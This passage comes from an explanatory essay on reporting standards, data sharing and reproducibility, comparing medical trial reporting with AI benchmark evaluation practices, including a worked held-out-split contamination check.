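A shared file format can make it easier to follow such advice. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that records who ran an evaluation, on which model, and with what settings and scoring rule. An optional second file holds each prompt, output and score. By May 2026, contributors had added more than 200,000 results to the project's repository. For example, LLaMA 65B has two scores on the MMLU knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, because two teams used different evaluation programs. The repository keeps both scores and records where each came from, so readers can see that they are not comparable.

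Batzner and colleagues accepted incomplete records because they would otherwise have had to reject many existing results. But a record can therefore meet the standard without including the settings or outputs needed to check it.

| Standard | Status at the end of 2026 | What it asks about measurement | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025 | Current | Variable, form of analysis, summary and time point of each outcome | Authors say where and how to get them |
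| TOP 2025 | Current, and journals choose the level | Materials, data and analysis code | Disclosed, shared or certified, depending on the level |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Apparently still a draft, voluntary | Construct, settings, uncertainty | Evaluators should "consider" item-level results |
| Every Eval Ever | In use, voluntary | Source, model, settings, scoring rule | Optional |

None of the four requires raw data in every case.

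### Do researchers comply?

Researchers have tested whether reporting standards for trials work. In 2012 Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed the CONSORT reporting standard published more complete reports on 25 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. Endorsing journals may also differ in other ways, such as having stricter editors.

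Journals that endorse a reporting standard still publish papers that do not follow it. In the COMPare project (2019), Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 new trials in five leading medical journals, all of them CONSORT endorsers, with what the researchers had planned. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without saying that they were new. The team wrote to the journals about the 58 trials with discrepancies that needed correcting, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

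Such checks require a specific plan. Flake and Fried cite a study which found that about a third of registrations for trials in psychology journals gave no specific information about measurement, so nobody could tell whether those researchers had switched instruments. Another study they cite found that nearly a third of 89,204 registered studies had changed their primary outcome after registration. Some of these changes may have been harmless, such as correcting a time point, and a change made before anyone has seen the results is much less worrying than one made afterwards.

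Promises to share data "on request" are rarely kept. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested data from 1,792 biomedical articles that offered to share it. They received 254 replies and the data for 123 articles, about 7% of the total. Authors may have been more willing to help someone with a specific scientific question, but a later researcher could not count on it.

Requiring authors to deposit their data before publication works much better. Hardwicke and colleagues (2018) studied articles in the journal *Cognition* before and after it introduced such a rule. The share of articles with data that others could use rose from about 6% (23 of 417) to 49% (85 of 174), though data sharing was already becoming more common, so the rule may not account for the whole increase. They then tried to recalculate the main results of 35 articles with usable data. They fully succeeded with 22, but needed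 the authors' help for 11 of those. Recalculation is the least demanding of the three checks, yet it often failed without help from someone who remembered how the original team had done the analysis.

AI evaluations appear to be further behind. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. It checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule came with a minimum set of details for repeating the evaluation, such as the prompt format and the randomness setting.

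| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Combinations lacking at least one of these details | 96.5% |
| Documentation completeness of the typical benchmark | 10.7% |
| Model and benchmark pairs that only one party has reported | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% |

Developers reported the least detail. Where a developer and an outside organisation had reported comparable results, the outside organisations gave 16.6% of the details and the developers gave none.

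These figures probably make reporting look somewhat worse than it is. Reuel and colleagues took the results from Every Eval Ever, whose contributors often copy them from leaderboards and articles. A developer may have published a setting in a technical report the contributor never opened. But a reader who finds the score on a leaderboard would not see the setting either. The details are also only a minimum. With all of them, others could run the model again, but they could not rescore the original answers without the saved outputs.

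### Privacy, cost and box-ticking

Some researchers object that raw data can expose the people in a study. Removing names does not always prevent this. At F-Secure, for example, colleagues might recognise one of the 24 developers from an office location and years of experience, and few people would want their employer to see their quality score. The usual reply is that researchers can leave out whatever the measurement doesn't require. Someone who rescores the programs needs a code for each developer and the method used, but not the developer's age or office.

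That doesn't work for interview recordings, because a voice or a life story can identify a patient. Approved researchers can instead examine such material on a secure computer without taking a copy. Restricted access was enough for the reanalysis of the antidepressant trials, for which the manufacturers gave patients' item scores to one research team rather than to the public. The original researchers have to plan for this, because patients can only consent to later uses they have been told about.

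Effort is a stronger objection to paperwork than to keeping data. Verma scored 1,319 answers in three ways, and each answer was at most 1,024 tokens long, so the whole set would take up at most about 5 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph. Filling in forms takes far more effort, as users of the Human Evaluation Datasheet found. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists have not been widely adopted because they impose a heavy burden and make teams repeat work. They fill in their evaluation cards automatically from existing records, and Every Eval Ever has converters that read the log files of three common evaluation programs. Automation works for settings that a computer records, such as a length limit. A log file doesn't show why the team chose a benchmark or what it told its human raters, so someone still has to write that down.

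Researchers can also complete a form without improving the measurement. A team could answer all six of Flake and Fried's questions about a script that judges the quality of programs by counting lines of code, and the script would be no more accurate. Flake and Fried accept this, and argue that openness helps because it lets others see the weakness. Others will see it only if they look, so a journal could ask a reviewer to rescore five programs or interviews using only the submitted files. This would reveal missing steps that a completed checklist can hide. Many reviewers don't have time for this, so it makes most sense for studies that will influence treatment or policy.

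### Test questions that leak into training

AI evaluations face a further objection that hardly arises in the other fields. If researchers publish a benchmark's questions and answers, developers may train models on them, either deliberately or by collecting text from the internet, and the models can then score well from memory. Releasing a benchmark makes the measurement easier to check, as releasing the instrument does for most experiments, but it can also make later measurements invalid.

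Outside researchers found faults in SWE-bench Verified's public tests, but models had also memorised parts of its public fixes. Cognition keeps its FrontierCode tasks private, which avoids this memorisation but prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for faults.

Canada's industry department recommends a compromise in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. Evaluators should be open by default but keep part of each test back, and use the private part to check for leaks. Suppose someone randomly divides 1,000 questions into equal public and private halves, and a model scores 85% on the public half and 72% on the private one. The standard error of the difference is

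$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{500} + \frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{500}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 points. The gap of 13 points is five times as large, so the model has almost certainly benefited from having seen the public questions or something close to them. With only 100 private questions the standard error would rise to 4.6 points, and a leak worth 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

This check misses some leaks. A developer could use the public questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. The model might then improve on both halves, leaving little or no gap, even if it got no better at other tasks. ISED therefore concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially, and notes that evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold.

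Withholding questions also limits what raw data evaluators can publish. A model's answer often repeats the question, so publishing the outputs would give away much of the test. Evaluators can still list, by number, the questions each model got right. Others could then recalculate the averages and see whether two models fail on the same questions, but they could not tell whether the stored answers were correct.

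Someone independent can check the private material instead. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. It recommends the same approach for questions about weapons or cyberattacks, which would be dangerous to publish even if no model trained on them. The public would get a description of how the evaluator built and checked the test, perhaps with invented examples. In July 2026 the US government also began a programme that tests volunteered models on data their developers can't see. The programme's first three tasks all involve analysing images, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), so it does not yet help with most benchmarks in this area.

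Secrecy is also hard to maintain. When an evaluator tests a commercial model over the internet, the questions pass through the developer's computers, so the evaluator needs an agreement that the developer will not keep them. Private questions also become less useful as models improve and nearly all score close to 100%. Once an evaluator has replaced such a test, it has much less reason to keep the old one secret and can publish the questions, the stored answers and every model's outputs together. Outsiders can then check scores that they previously had to take on trust.
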